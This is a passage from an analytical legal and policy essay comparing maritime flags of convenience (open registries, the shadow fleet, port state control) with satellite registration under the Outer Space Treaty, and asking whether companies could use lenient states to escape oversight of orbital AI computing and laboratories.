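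Próspera supports the jurisdiction-shopping objection more strongly than HavenCo does. Companies that wanted to try risky treatments on people found a government on Earth willing to allow it. They can also arrange to use more than one country. *Unregulated gene therapy for longevity to launch* (Flook, 2026) reports that Minicircle has opened a waiting list for a klotho therapy that the FDA has not approved, and will offer it in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama. If Honduras finally shuts the zone, the company could still use the other two countries.

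The same facts count against a strong version of the claim that the law follows the firm. Minicircle has its headquarters in Texas, and Clinical Trials Finder lists an Austin clinic as one of the two sites for its klotho and follistatin trial. American officials could easily find its managers. The United States could use the nationality principle to forbid its companies to give unapproved gene therapies abroad, but it has not done so, and Minicircle advertises the treatment openly.

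## Flags of convenience at sea and their first counterparts in space

Próspera has hosted a few small biotechnology companies for about five years. Merchant shipping offers a much longer record of businesses choosing their own regulators, because shipowners have registered vessels in lenient states on a large scale for about a century. Space lawyers often compare satellites to ships, since Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty ties a satellite to its State of registry much as the law of the sea ties a ship to its flag State.

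### How an open registry works

A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, known as its flag state. On the high seas, that state's law governs the condition of the ship, the training of the crew and their terms of employment. Von der Dunk (2012), in *Towards ‘Flags of Convenience’ in Space?*, calls this quasi-territorial jurisdiction, because a ship is not actually part of its flag state's territory. When a ship enters another country's port, that country's law usually takes priority.

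Some states keep their registers mainly for their own citizens and companies. Others run open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships, have few nationality requirements and offer owners some benefit, according to the United Nations trade agency's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (UNCTAD, 2025). A Greek family with a tanker might register it in Liberia through a company set up for the purpose. The family pays a registration fee and an annual charge based on the ship's size. The tanker never has to visit Liberia, and its crew can come from anywhere. The registry's staff may also be elsewhere. LISCR, the company that runs the Liberian registry, gives its address as Dulles, Virginia, in its *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026).

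Taghdiri's *Flags of Convenience and the Commercial Space Flight Industry* lists several ways a flag of convenience saves the owner money: minimal taxes, no citizenship requirement and less enforcement of domestic and international rules. An officer of the first shipping company to switch from the American to the Panamanian flag said the chief advantage was relief from constant boiler and hull inspections and from rules about the crew's quarters and food. Flying a foreign flag to avoid restrictions is older than open registries. In the sixteenth century, English merchants sailed under the Spanish flag to get around Spain's monopoly on trade with the West Indies.

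The flag state earns fees and taxes from ships that require little from it. A registry that becomes stricter risks losing customers, because owners can register their ships elsewhere. David Heindel of the International Transport Workers' Federation, which has long campaigned against flags of convenience, argues that industry profits from opacity and flag states profit from leniency. Chambers quotes him in *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags* as saying that this ambiguity is "built into the business model".

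Three open registries now dominate the market. The table's newest figures, in deadweight tons (a measure of how much a ship can carry), come from UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026).

| Registry | January 2025 (million tons) | January 2026 (million tons) | Share of world fleet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 424 | 447 | about 18% |
| Panama | 371 | 350 | about 14% |
| Marshall Islands | 305 | 318 | about 13% |

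Together with Singapore and Hong Kong, these registries hold 58 percent of the world's carrying capacity. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the share of the ten largest open registries at 55 percent. Most of the owners are in other countries. At the start of 2025, Greek owners had 88 percent of their tonnage under foreign flags, Japanese owners 84 percent and American owners 77 percent, according to UNCTAD. Choosing a foreign flag is therefore normal, and most owners who do it are not hiding anything.

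### The genuine link

Governments had noticed the problem by 1958, when the Convention on the High Seas left each state free to set its own conditions for registering ships but required a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. In particular, the state had to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over ships flying its flag. Von der Dunk explains this as a compromise. States would not give up their right to decide which ships to register, so the drafters hoped that listing a flag state's duties would make it take an interest in its ships.

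The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea replaced the earlier treaty for most states. Article 91 repeats the requirement of a genuine link, and Article 94 sets out the flag state's duties in more detail, including ensuring that ships are surveyed regularly and have qualified officers. Neither article defines the link or gives other states a right to ignore the flag of a ship that lacks one.

International courts have not filled the gap. In 1960 the International Court of Justice was asked whether Liberia and Panama were among the "largest ship-owning nations", which were entitled to seats on an international safety committee. It counted the tonnage on their registers and treated the real owners' nationality as irrelevant.

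The leading case on the 1982 convention concerned the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but its owner was Cypriot, its manager Scottish and its officers Ukrainian. After seizing the ship in 1997, Guinea argued that it need not recognize the flag because there was no genuine link. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in 1999. It held that the rule was meant to make flag states carry out their duties, not to let other states challenge a registration. A state that suspects neglect may report it to the flag state, which must then investigate. The tribunal took the same approach in 2014 in the case of the Panamanian tanker *Virginia G*.

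A 1986 UN treaty would have required ships to be partly owned or crewed by nationals of their flag state, but too few states ratified it for it to take effect. In April 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved guidelines on checking owners and documents. Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags* notes that no binding international framework governs ship registration, and Bureau Veritas' *Class & statutory* describes the guidelines as consistent with each state's sovereign right to run its own registry. Von der Dunk proposes a genuine-link rule for satellites, but a rule that simply copied the maritime wording would probably be just as hard to enforce.

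### Reflagging, false flags and the Russian register

A government that wants to act against a ship can press the flag state to discipline it or strike it off the register. The owner can respond by registering the ship in another state, which is called reflagging. The first flag state loses its authority over the ship, and the government has to start again with the second. UNCTAD reports that the average time between a ship coming under sanctions and changing its flag fell by half in 2025.

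The clearest recent example is the shadow fleet, a group of mostly old tankers with obscure owners that carry oil in defiance of sanctions. *Russian flag refuge* (2026), by CREA, a research center that tracks Russian fuel exports, follows these ships from one flag to the next. They began in open registries, which were cheap and made few checks. The European Union, Britain and the United States then pressured the registries. Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned shadow vessel, and Panama cut the number on its register by almost two-thirds. After the EU and Britain imposed sanctions on the company that operates the Comoros registry, registrations of shadow vessels there collapsed within months.

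Many of the ships then turned to false flags. Unlike a ship under a flag of convenience, which has a real registration in a state that may not supervise it well, a ship under a false flag claims a registration that does not exist, sometimes with papers from a fake registry's website. IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships* dates the first complaint to 2017, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported about 73 ships using its flag without permission. The IMO's list of falsely flagged ships reached 470 by the end of 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* that the list had grown by about a quarter, to 587, by November 2026.

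The shipping data firm Windward has identified 22 fraudulent registries, some in the names of countries that have no international registry. It calculates that around 90 percent of the tankers using such registries are under Western sanctions.

Sailing under a false flag is risky because a ship without a real registration has no nationality and no state to protect it. Article 110 of the law of the sea convention lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the vessel is stateless. On December 1, 2026, an EU naval force used this power in the Arabian Sea to board the *Soufia 1*, a sanctioned tanker, and confirmed that it had no nationality. European countries have detained others. CREA credits detentions with cutting the number of falsely flagged shadow vessels from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June 2026. CREA counts only ships in the Russian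 trade, so its figure could fall while the IMO's worldwide total rose.

Some of those ships moved to Russia's register, which added 107 vessels between January 2025 and June 2026, 87 percent of them already under sanctions. Foreign pressure that worked on Barbados and the Comoros has not worked on Russia, which wants the ships to keep sailing. But when the Russian gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in March 2026 and drifted across the Mediterranean for more than a month, Russia mounted no salvage operation and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship.

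A major power with its own rockets and its own reasons to shelter a company would be a more dependable haven in space than the small country with an undemanding registry that people usually worry about. The shadow fleet suggests that the small country would give in if larger ones cared enough to press it.

### How ports make up for weak flags

Governments can regulate ships without relying on the flag state, because a ship earns money by delivering cargo, and in port it is on another country's territory. Under port state control, a country inspects the foreign ships that enter its ports. Inspectors check each ship's certificates, condition and crew against international conventions on safety, pollution and labor, and they can detain a dangerous ship until the owner fixes it.

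European countries coordinated their inspections in 1982 through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, four years after the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany. Members share their results, so inspectors in Marseille are likely to check a ship that failed in Rotterdam. They also rank flags on white, gray and black lists by how often each flag's ships are detained, and they inspect ships from poorly performing flags more often. Members carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year, and about 4 percent of those in 2023 and 2024 ended in detention. Asian and Pacific countries have a similar agreement, the Tokyo Memorandum.

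When inspectors detain a ship, its owner loses days of earnings, so owners have reason to avoid flags that attract inspectors, and registries have a commercial reason to turn away the worst ships. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports how the International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade association, scored flags on 19 criteria, including their port inspection records. The five largest open registers (Bahamas, Liberia, Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one poor mark, as did China, Greece and Japan. By this measure, the largest flags of convenience do not look lawless, although a shipowners' association has an interest in presenting them well, and some of the criteria concern which treaties a state has ratified.

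Port inspections are less thorough than good supervision by a flag state. The Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, was registered in the Marshall Islands. Taghdiri cites a congressman who said the Coast Guard spent two to three weeks inspecting an American-flagged rig of this kind, but four to eight hours on the safety examination of a foreign-flagged one. Port inspectors also do nothing about the taxes an owner has avoided.

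Owners can also avoid strict ports. UNCTAD notes that some shadow fleet tankers have gone without recent inspections. According to TradeWinds, the Chamber of Shipping added Gabon, Guinea-Bissau and landlocked Eswatini to its 2024/2025 table because their fleets had grown so fast, and raised concerns about their safety standards.

### Two predictions about space

Von der Dunk, who teaches space law at the University of Nebraska, asked in 2012 whether any country was already offering a flag of convenience for spacecraft. He compared about a dozen national space laws, focusing on what happens after an accident. If a private satellite causes damage, the launching State pays the victims and then tries to recover the money from the operator. A government that wanted to attract operators could limit how much they had to repay, or let them operate without insurance.

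He found that the rules differed between countries, but none offered obviously better terms. American law capped an operator's repayment at no more than $500 million, and the highest cap in any license up to then appeared to be $261 million. France and Austria used a figure of about €60 million. Britain's statute set no fixed cap on repayment, and Swedish and Norwegian law did not require insurance. A company could not escape repayment by choosing a country with no space law either, because after a large accident that country's government would use any other law it could find to recover its money.

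Von der Dunk gave two further reasons to expect restraint. A space accident would be likely to harm the launching country first, which gives governments a strong interest in safe equipment. The Liability Convention also sets no fixed limit on the launching State's liability, so a country that sold cheap flags for satellites would risk its own money. At sea, the shipowner normally pays for damage and the flag state owes nothing.

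Even so, he thought the danger would grow, because the more countries join the business, the more likely it is that one of them will accept the risk for short-term gain. He also saw a warning in Sea Launch, a company that fired rockets from a floating platform in the Pacific. The platform and its control ship were originally registered in Liberia, so the space business had already used a maritime flag of convenience. American licensing dealt with most of the safety questions in that case, since Boeing, a leading partner, was an American firm that the United States could regulate.

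Taghdiri, writing about space tourism in 2013, was more pessimistic, accepting that state liability makes space different from the sea but doubting that anyone could enforce it. If two states cannot settle a claim under the Liability Convention, either can ask for a claims commission, but its award is binding only if both have agreed to that. The International Court of Justice can likewise hear the dispute only if both states consent. In 1978 a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The cleanup cost about C$14 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

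Taghdiri thinks economic sanctions would not help much, citing a study by the political scientist Robert Pape, which found that sanctions had succeeded in only five of 115 cases. A country might therefore decide that the business it could attract was worth more than a liability it might never have to pay in full.

The shadow fleet is a reason to doubt part of this argument. Pape counted attempts to change the behavior of whole states, often on matters they considered vital. For most countries that run a registry, it is a small business, and sanctions on a single company were enough to remove many of the worst ships from the Comoros register. A small state would also find it harder than the Soviet Union, a superpower, to refuse a bill like Canada's.

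Von der Dunk's argument has a more serious weakness for AI computing, however, because the liability he relies on is for physical damage. It gives a government little reason to ask what a satellite's computers are doing. The Registration Convention requires little detail about this either. A state must report who launched the object, its designation, the date and place of launch, its basic orbit and its "general function". A registry could be strict about insurance and debris without checking the AI models aboard. Taghdiri's prediction is therefore more plausible for data centers than for the tourist vehicles it was about, which can crash. The same is largely true of a laboratory, unless its work could cause harm on the ground.

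The Space Review's *Patent rights and flags of convenience in outer space* made a similar point about patents earlier, in 2011. It says the United States extended its patent law in 1990 to spacecraft under its jurisdiction or control, but a competitor could freely use an American invention aboard a satellite registered in a country where the inventor held no patent. The registering country would have no accident to fear, because copying an invention causes no damage or injury. The article argued that space ventures were still too prominent and too hard to start for this to be an immediate problem.

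### Tonga, Rwanda and Swarm

Tonga was the first small state to make a business of space rights. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, stays over the same spot on Earth, and the number of useful positions is limited. Around 1990, Tonga asked the International Telecommunication Union for 16 of them over the Pacific, although it had no satellites. Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that then ran most international satellite links, objected that Tonga was speculating. Tonga ended up with about six positions and offered them to foreign operators for roughly $2 million a year each.

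Tonga's arrangement resembled an open ship registry in that a country with no industry of its own charged foreigners to use its sovereign rights. But Tonga was selling its place in a queue. Its customers wanted a good position over Asia and the Pacific and did not need Tonga to overlook anything they were doing.

In 2021 Rwanda filed for two constellations with a total of about 327,000 satellites, some 18 times the number now in orbit. The company behind the plan was E-Space, started by Greg Wyler, the American founder of the satellite internet company OneWeb. E-Space had offices in France and the United States and could have applied there. Rwanda wanted to build a space industry, and the filing cost it little.

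A filing with the Union is only a claim to frequencies. It does not permit anyone to launch a satellite, and it does not make Rwanda the State of registry. Rwanda has seven years from the filing to bring the frequencies into use, and must then meet deadlines for deploying the rest of each constellation. E-Space launched three test satellites in 2022 from New Zealand on a rocket built by the American company Rocket Lab. The episode shows that a company can find a distant government to sponsor an enormous plan, but it is not evidence that Rwanda would supervise the company leniently.

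Cummings proposed estimating how common such arrangements are from the passenger lists of recent rideshare launches, in which dozens of small satellites share one rocket. The study would compare the country that registered each satellite with the country that licensed its radio. If the countries differed, the company might have been "flagging out" its spectrum rights to avoid a slower or stricter regulator. Two countries could then each claim jurisdiction over part of the same satellite.

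According to the study's abstract, companies are doing this, but the abstract states the result in advance and gives no counts. Even a mismatch would not prove evasion, because a company may license its radio in the country where its customers or ground stations are. The study is better evidence that specialists take the practice seriously than of how common it is.

In 2017 Swarm Technologies, a California startup, asked the FCC for permission to operate four satellites, each smaller than a paperback book. The FCC refused because the satellites might be too small to track reliably, which would make collisions harder to avoid. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket carrying satellites for many customers. None of the companies and agencies involved in the launch stopped Swarm for lacking an American license.

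The FCC then investigated, and in December 2018 Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and accept closer oversight. Swarm could not easily have ignored the agency, since its offices were in California and its business plan required American customers and many more satellites. The FCC still approved a constellation of 150 Swarm satellites in 2019, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

Swarm's case supports the view that a firm remains subject to its home country's law wherever it operates. But the $900,000 fine came only after the satellites were in orbit, and it could not bring them back. A company that needed only one launch to do something forbidden, and expected to make more than $900,000 from it, might have accepted the fine as a cost of doing business. Today the FCC would be less likely to miss a large data center constellation than four tiny satellites on a crowded rocket.

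None of these companies chose a State of registry to do work that its home country had banned. Tonga and Rwanda dealt in radio rights, and Swarm broke an American rule without moving to another country. So far, companies have sought flags of convenience in space mainly to get frequencies sooner or more easily.

### Ship and satellite compared

Satellites differ from ships in ways that make a flag of convenience harder to obtain but also harder for other countries to counteract.

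| | Merchant ship | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for damage | Normally the owner and its insurer | Every launching State, permanently |
| Starting out | Can sail from any suitable port | Needs a rocket from one of about a dozen countries |
| Changing registry | Quick, and the owner can repeat it | Possible only between launching States |
| Having no registry | Stateless, and warships may board it | Still has launching States, and no state has a right to board it |
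| Foreign inspection | At the next port | None once it is in orbit |

Once a shipowner reflags a ship, the old flag state has no further responsibility for it, but a launching State stays liable for damage a spacecraft causes. If there are several launching States, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. This gives the United States a reason to examine a foreign customer before launch, at least for the risk of a collision.

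**Launch sites.** A satellite company has far fewer countries to launch from than a shipowner has ports to use, so it can less easily avoid one it dislikes. Any of those countries can refuse to launch a payload, which is a stronger power than any port inspector has. But a country can use that power only before launch, and the operator can change the satellite's software afterward.

**Re-registration**, the tactic that has helped the shadow fleet most, is barely available in orbit, because only a launching State may register a satellite. An owner can still sell a satellite without moving its registration, as in the earlier example of the sale to Singapore. Something close to this happened in 1998, when the Dutch company New Skies took over satellites in orbit from Intelsat. The Netherlands later told the United Nations that it was neither a launching State nor the State of registry, but it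 accepted responsibility for operating the satellites and said it had jurisdiction and control. A less willing government could have used the same facts to argue that another State was responsible for the satellites. That argument would have depended on the meaning of "appropriate State".

Flags of convenience became less dangerous largely because ships have to visit countries that can inspect them, which satellites never do. The same difference affects patent law, according to The Space Review. If a Panamanian ship brings copied goods to the United States, the patent holder can use American law to stop their sale there, but a device used only in orbit has no destination country. An orbital data center falls between these two cases. Its results reach Earth through ground stations and customers' accounts, so a government can regulate their sale. But an AI model's answer tells an inspector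 little about how the company trained the model or what else it is running. A capsule of biological samples is more like a ship's cargo, because officials can open it where it lands.

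## Whether Article VI can bind a lenient state

Other countries can't inspect a satellite in port as they can a ship, so they have to rely on the state responsible for it to supervise the work aboard, as Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires. If every state took this requirement seriously, a firm would have trouble finding a haven, but the treaty leaves the key terms undefined and provides no court to enforce them.

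### The American and Soviet compromise

In 1962 the Soviet Union, which opposed private business on principle, proposed that only states operate in space. The United States expected few companies to go there soon, and even for communications satellites it set up a single government-backed company, Comsat, but it did not want to rule out private business. Under the resulting compromise, which von der Dunk (2011) sums up in *The Origins of Authorisation* as "private activity but public responsibility", companies could work in space as long as some state took responsibility for them.

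The UN General Assembly adopted the compromise in a resolution of December 1963, and Article VI repeated it almost word for word in 1967, with one important change. The resolution required "the State concerned" to authorize and supervise a company, which fairly clearly meant a state responsible for the company's activities. The treaty gives the job to "the appropriate State", which could mean that only one of several responsible states has to do it.

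In *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* (2018), the space lawyer Laura Montgomery reads this history as mainly a concern about who would pay for accidents. The American counterproposal of December 1962 did promise that states would be liable for deaths, injuries and property damage. Montgomery cites a suggestion by James Dunstan, another space lawyer, that a state need supervise only activities that could expose it to a claim. This would leave most orbital computing unsupervised. However, the treaty covers payment for damage separately, in Article VII, and Article VI would add little if it were only about money.

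### One firm and four states

Article VI makes states responsible for their "national activities" in space, a term the treaty doesn't define. Von der Dunk finds three readings among lawyers. Some think the term means the activities of a state's nationals, including its companies. Others think the responsible states are the launching States, which are also liable under Article VII. A third group thinks a state is responsible for whatever it has the legal power to control, whether because the work is done from its territory, by its nationals or aboard an object on its register.

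Suppose a company incorporated in Ireland runs a data center satellite from a control room in Brazil. The satellite took off from India. The company's Jamaican subsidiary ordered the launch, and Jamaica registered the satellite. (Nothing here depends on these countries' actual laws.)

| Reading of "national activities" | What makes a state responsible | Responsible for the computing |
|---|---|---|
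| Nationality | The operator is its national | Ireland |
| Launch | It is a launching State | India, and Jamaica if the subsidiary's order counts |
| Jurisdiction | It has legal power over the activity | Brazil, Ireland and Jamaica |

The launch reading fits badly with what companies do in space. A satellite may work for years after its launch, and a company may buy it in orbit. Under this reading, the buyer's government would never be responsible for the satellite, however closely it controlled the buyer. The jurisdiction reading has some support in the 1979 Moon Agreement and a 1982 General Assembly resolution on satellite broadcasting, which both connect a state's responsibility to its jurisdiction. But few states have joined the Moon Agreement, and the resolution is not binding.

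These readings affect how much a firm would have to move to escape a strict government. If Jamaica were the lenient state in the example, registering the satellite there would gain the company little under the jurisdiction reading, because Ireland and Brazil would still be responsible. The company would also have to move its incorporation and its control room. Under the nationality reading, it might only have to reincorporate, which is cheap. But reincorporating might not be enough, because lawyers disagree about whether a company's nationality depends on its place of incorporation, its headquarters or its shareholders.

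Lawyers also disagree about whether Jamaica could register the satellite. Only a launching State may register it, and Jamaica's claim to be one rests on the subsidiary's purchase. Governments that want to cover every possible liability tend to assume that a private purchase counts. On a narrower view, only a state's own purchase counts, so a firm could not choose its registry by choosing which subsidiary placed the order.

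India remains liable for damage the satellite causes, but loses control of it when the Brazilian ground station takes over. India could use the launch contract to require the company to reimburse it for any claim. Von der Dunk thinks it would do better to insist on registering the satellite itself, which would give it continuing jurisdiction. A launching country worried about a lenient registry could therefore refuse to let the satellite be registered there.

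If several states are responsible, "appropriate State" might mean that only one of them has to supervise. Lawyers have proposed the launching State, the state most closely involved, or the state from which the company mainly operates. In practice, each state with a space licensing law has treated itself as the appropriate one for whatever its law covers.

That practice leaves gaps between national laws. In *Authorization of Space Activities*, written with Jah and Hobe, Setsuko Aoki notes that most states regulate space activities on their territory and by their nationals elsewhere, but some regulate only one of these. A company could incorporate in a state that regulates only its territory and work from a state that regulates only its nationals. Neither state's licensing law would then apply. Aoki adds that the company's national state is still internationally responsible for a wrongful act,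 whatever its own law covers. Even so, no licensing authority would have checked the company's work beforehand.

### How much supervision is enough

Under ordinary international law, a state isn't automatically responsible for what its companies do. If a French factory poisons a river that flows into Germany, Germany would usually have to show that France failed to take reasonable care to prevent it, which lawyers call a failure of due diligence. Von der Dunk argues that Article VI removes this condition for activities in space, so that a state is responsible for a company's actions as it would be for those of its own agencies.

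The wording of Article VI favors the strict reading, because it makes states responsible for companies' activities in space and, separately, for "assuring" that companies comply with the treaty. A softer reading is possible, under which a state that licensed a company carefully and was then deceived might claim to have met its duties to license, supervise and assure compliance. Under the strict reading, the United States was responsible for Swarm's unlicensed satellites as soon as they began operating in space, but under the softer one it could point out that the FCC had refused permission and later fined the company.

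Even the strict reading asks less of a lenient state than it may seem to. The state answers for breaches of the treaty and of other international law, and the treaty has few rules that a company is likely to break. Schaefer (2017), in *Statement of Matthew P. Schaefer*, offered a Senate subcommittee a checklist of them. A government should ask whether a company:

- claims land on the Moon or another celestial body
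- might interfere with other countries' activities
- might contaminate a celestial body
- would allow visits to its stations there
- respects the ownership of foreign spacecraft

None of this concerns the model a computer is training or the risks a patient has agreed to take. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to supervise its companies, but it doesn't require the state to adopt another country's rules. If a company trained a model in orbit in breach of German AI law, that alone would not put its state in breach of the treaty.

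Article VI also does not say how closely the state must watch. Schaefer, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that the ordinary meaning of "continuing supervision" is recurring monitoring. He concludes that the United States could comply by requiring companies to report important changes as they happen and file an annual report. Montgomery goes further, arguing that even an agency that shows up only after an accident might be providing continuing supervision.

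Moriba Jah takes a much stricter view. Jah takes supervision to mean critical watching that leaves no activity unsupervised, and is certain that no government can provide it. To remedy this, Jah would refuse authorization to companies that did not supply the data a government needs to watch them.

Schaefer's version is closer to what governments do, and a lenient state could meet it with little more than paperwork. An annual report may be enough for a satellite that photographs crops for ten years, but it is a poor way to supervise a computer whose operator can load a different AI model in an afternoon. Jah's standard would suit the computer better, but a state could easily defend the weaker standard when most other states follow it.

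### Claims between states

If a state does not supervise its companies at all, another state may protest, demand compliance and seek compensation for any resulting harm. A private victim has no such right under the treaty and would have to persuade a government to take up the case.

The Outer Space Treaty has no clause that sends disputes to a court, so a case could reach the International Court of Justice only if the states involved consented. Some states have accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, but Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that currently does, and it makes exceptions. A lenient state that had not consented could decline to appear.

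The Liability Convention has its own procedure, which covers only damage. The injured state presents its claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If negotiations have not settled the claim after another year, either side can demand a three-member claims commission, though no state has ever used one. Unless both states have agreed to be bound, the commission's award is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

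Only one accident, the breakup of Cosmos 954 over Canada in January 1978, has led to a formal claim under the convention. The satellite carried a nuclear reactor, and Canada and the United States searched for the debris for months.

| Cosmos 954 | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Canada's approximate cost of search and cleanup | 14 million |
| Canada's claim against the Soviet Union | 6.04 million |
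| Soviet payment under the 1981 settlement | 3 million |

The payment was about a fifth of Canada's costs, but about half of what Canada asked for. Canada had claimed only the extra costs of the operation, not those it would have paid anyway, such as regular salaries. Comparing the payment with the full cost, as Taghdiri does, therefore makes the procedure look weaker than it was. Still, the Soviet Union took three years to settle and did not admit liability. Canada also had unusually good evidence, since the debris was radioactive, lay on Canadian soil and came from a satellite the Soviet Union admitted was its own.

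If a state breaches Article VI and no such damage results, the most likely penalty is economic. Schaefer warned Congress that if the United States neglected its duty, foreign governments might shut American space companies out of their markets and foreign investors might stay away. He was arguing for legislation, and there is little sign that any government has retaliated in this way. But small states are more exposed to such pressure, as the registries that dropped the shadow fleet found.

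A state could also stay outside the treaty. More than 110 states have joined, including all the major space powers, but dozens have not. Article VI doesn't bind a non-party by treaty, although many lawyers think its main principles bind every state as customary law. But Article VIII gives jurisdiction and control only to a "State Party" that registers an object, so an operator based in a non-party would have a weaker claim to be free of other countries' law. The non-party would probably also need a rocket from a member country, which would be liable for the satellite.

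A state that has joined the Outer Space Treaty can leave by giving a year's notice. None has, though Saudi Arabia withdrew from the less popular Moon Agreement in 2024. Schaefer notes that withdrawal might not end duties that have become customary law, and that if the United States left, other powers would probably follow. A lenient state has little reason to withdraw when it can stay in the treaty and supervise its companies loosely.

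### Harm through data or a released model

A company might train an AI model in orbit that is very good at breaking into computers, and publish it. If criminals then used the model to shut down a hospital in Madrid, patients could die and the hospital could lose money and records.

Spain would have difficulty claiming under the Liability Convention. The convention defines damage to include death, injury and loss of property, so the deaths at least would count. But it makes a launching State pay only for damage "caused by its space object". The satellite only sent a file to the ground, where other people copied it, ran it on their own machines and attacked the hospital. A claims commission would probably find this too remote, and it would be even less likely to award the hospital its lost income.

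A state can be responsible under Article VI even if no object falls and no damage occurs. If no state had authorized or supervised the company, the state that should have done so was in breach before the criminals saw the model. Spain could demand that that state begin supervising the company, without having to prove that supervision would have prevented the attack. Spain might also claim compensation if it could prove this, but that would be hard.

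If the state had licensed the company and collected a report every year, Spain's case would be much weaker, and Spain would have to find some other obligation that the state had broken. International law forbids a state to knowingly let others use its territory to injure another country, but lawyers could argue about whether this rule covers a satellite, which is under a state's jurisdiction but not on its territory. A careless licensing system might therefore protect a state from such claims better than having no system.

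### The gap in American law

The United States has more private space activity than any other country and isn't trying to attract companies with lax rules, yet no US agency has clear authority to approve new kinds of missions. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) acknowledges that orbital computing, manufacturing in space and inhabited commercial stations fall outside the powers Congress has granted. This gap covers both AI data centers and private laboratories. British and French law, by contrast, require a license for space activities in general.

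The FCC licensed Earendil-1, a satellite meant to reflect sunlight toward Earth, and stated that concerns about its purpose were outside the agency's jurisdiction, according to Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026). Representative Zoe Lofgren raised the case at a House hearing in July.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sometimes tried to fill the gap through its prelaunch payload reviews. In 1999 it would not clear a nuclear-powered space tug because it could find no agency that would supervise the tug in orbit. In 2004 it cleared a prototype space habitat from Bigelow Aerospace without raising the issue of supervision. In 2014 it encouraged the same company's plans for a habitat on the Moon but did not fully clear them. In 2016 it approved a lunar lander from Moon Express, reasoning that it could hold the company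 to the promises in its application. It warned, however, that later missions might need new legislation.

### Montgomery's argument and the replies

Montgomery argues that the FAA had no right to refuse a launch on these grounds. The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts distinguish treaties that take effect by themselves from those that need a statute first. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a dispute over a treaty with Spain that said land grants "shall be ratified". The Court initially held that the grants had no legal effect until Congress acted. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it ruled that the president could not make state courts obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice, because the UN Charter did not take effect by itself and Congress had passed no law to enforce the judgment.

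Montgomery finds the same kind of language in Article VI, under which private activities "shall require" authorization in the future. Somebody must also decide which activities need authorization, what form it takes and how often an agency should check on those activities. The Constitution leaves these policy choices to Congress. Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1967 that only the provisions he had identified took effect by themselves, and Article VI was not one of them.

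If Montgomery is right, an agency cannot refuse a license just because no one will supervise the rest of the mission. A company with its launch and radio licenses could then do anything in orbit that Congress had not regulated. She thinks this is consistent with the treaty, since Article VI does not say that every activity needs oversight. She suggests that if it did, an astronaut might need federal permission to brush their teeth.

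Paul Dembling, NASA's general counsel and a member of the American delegation, took a different view in 1967. He wrote that Article VI would prohibit "strictly private, unregulated activity" in space as a matter of treaty obligation. Montgomery gives this reading little weight because it goes beyond the text and because Dembling did not discuss whether the article takes effect without a statute. But Dembling was describing what the United States had promised other countries, while Goldberg was asked about American domestic law, so both could have been right.

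Montgomery presented the argument at a Senate hearing in the spring of 2017, where Schaefer also testified. Schaefer told the senators that the international duty remains whether or not Article VI takes effect by itself in American courts. He also answered the objection about everyday activities, suggesting that Congress could exempt what people ordinarily do aboard a station.

Schaefer also found a statute that might help the FAA. It requires the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, to carry out the launch law consistently with American treaty obligations. The FAA could therefore rely on an act of Congress, and not on Article VI alone, when it considers the treaty in a payload review. Montgomery thinks the FAA's statutory power over foreign policy concerns doesn't extend that far, and notes that it applies only to payloads that need no other federal license. That excludes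 most satellites, which need a license from the FCC.

Montgomery is more convincing about what agencies may do once a satellite is in orbit. Even Schaefer acknowledges that when Congress gave the department power over re-entry in 1998, it indicated that this power did not extend to activities in orbit. Schaefer's argument about the treaty is stronger, since Montgomery's paper explicitly does not analyze what the United States owes other countries. The United States may therefore have a duty to supervise a data center in orbit without any American agency having the power to do so.

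This gap could also drive companies abroad. Schaefer warned that investors want certainty, and that a company unable to get an American license for a new activity might look for a country willing to grant one. The company would be moving to get a license rather than to avoid oversight, but the country it chose might be less demanding.

### A certificate nobody has to get

Congress has known about the gap for years, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) traces the failed attempts to fill it. A 2015 law required the Obama administration to propose a system, and the administration chose the Department of Transportation to run it. Republicans preferred the Department of Commerce, and a bill giving Commerce the job nearly passed in 2018. In 2023 the Biden administration sent Congress a proposal just before a House committee took up a very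 different bill, and the effort stalled again. The two departments have competed for the job throughout.

On August 13, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14335, which told the Department of Commerce to propose a way to authorize missions that Article VI covers but existing rules do not clearly govern. Its stated aim was to speed approvals. The order led to a draft in December and then to the voluntary certification that the Office of Space Commerce proposed in March 2026.

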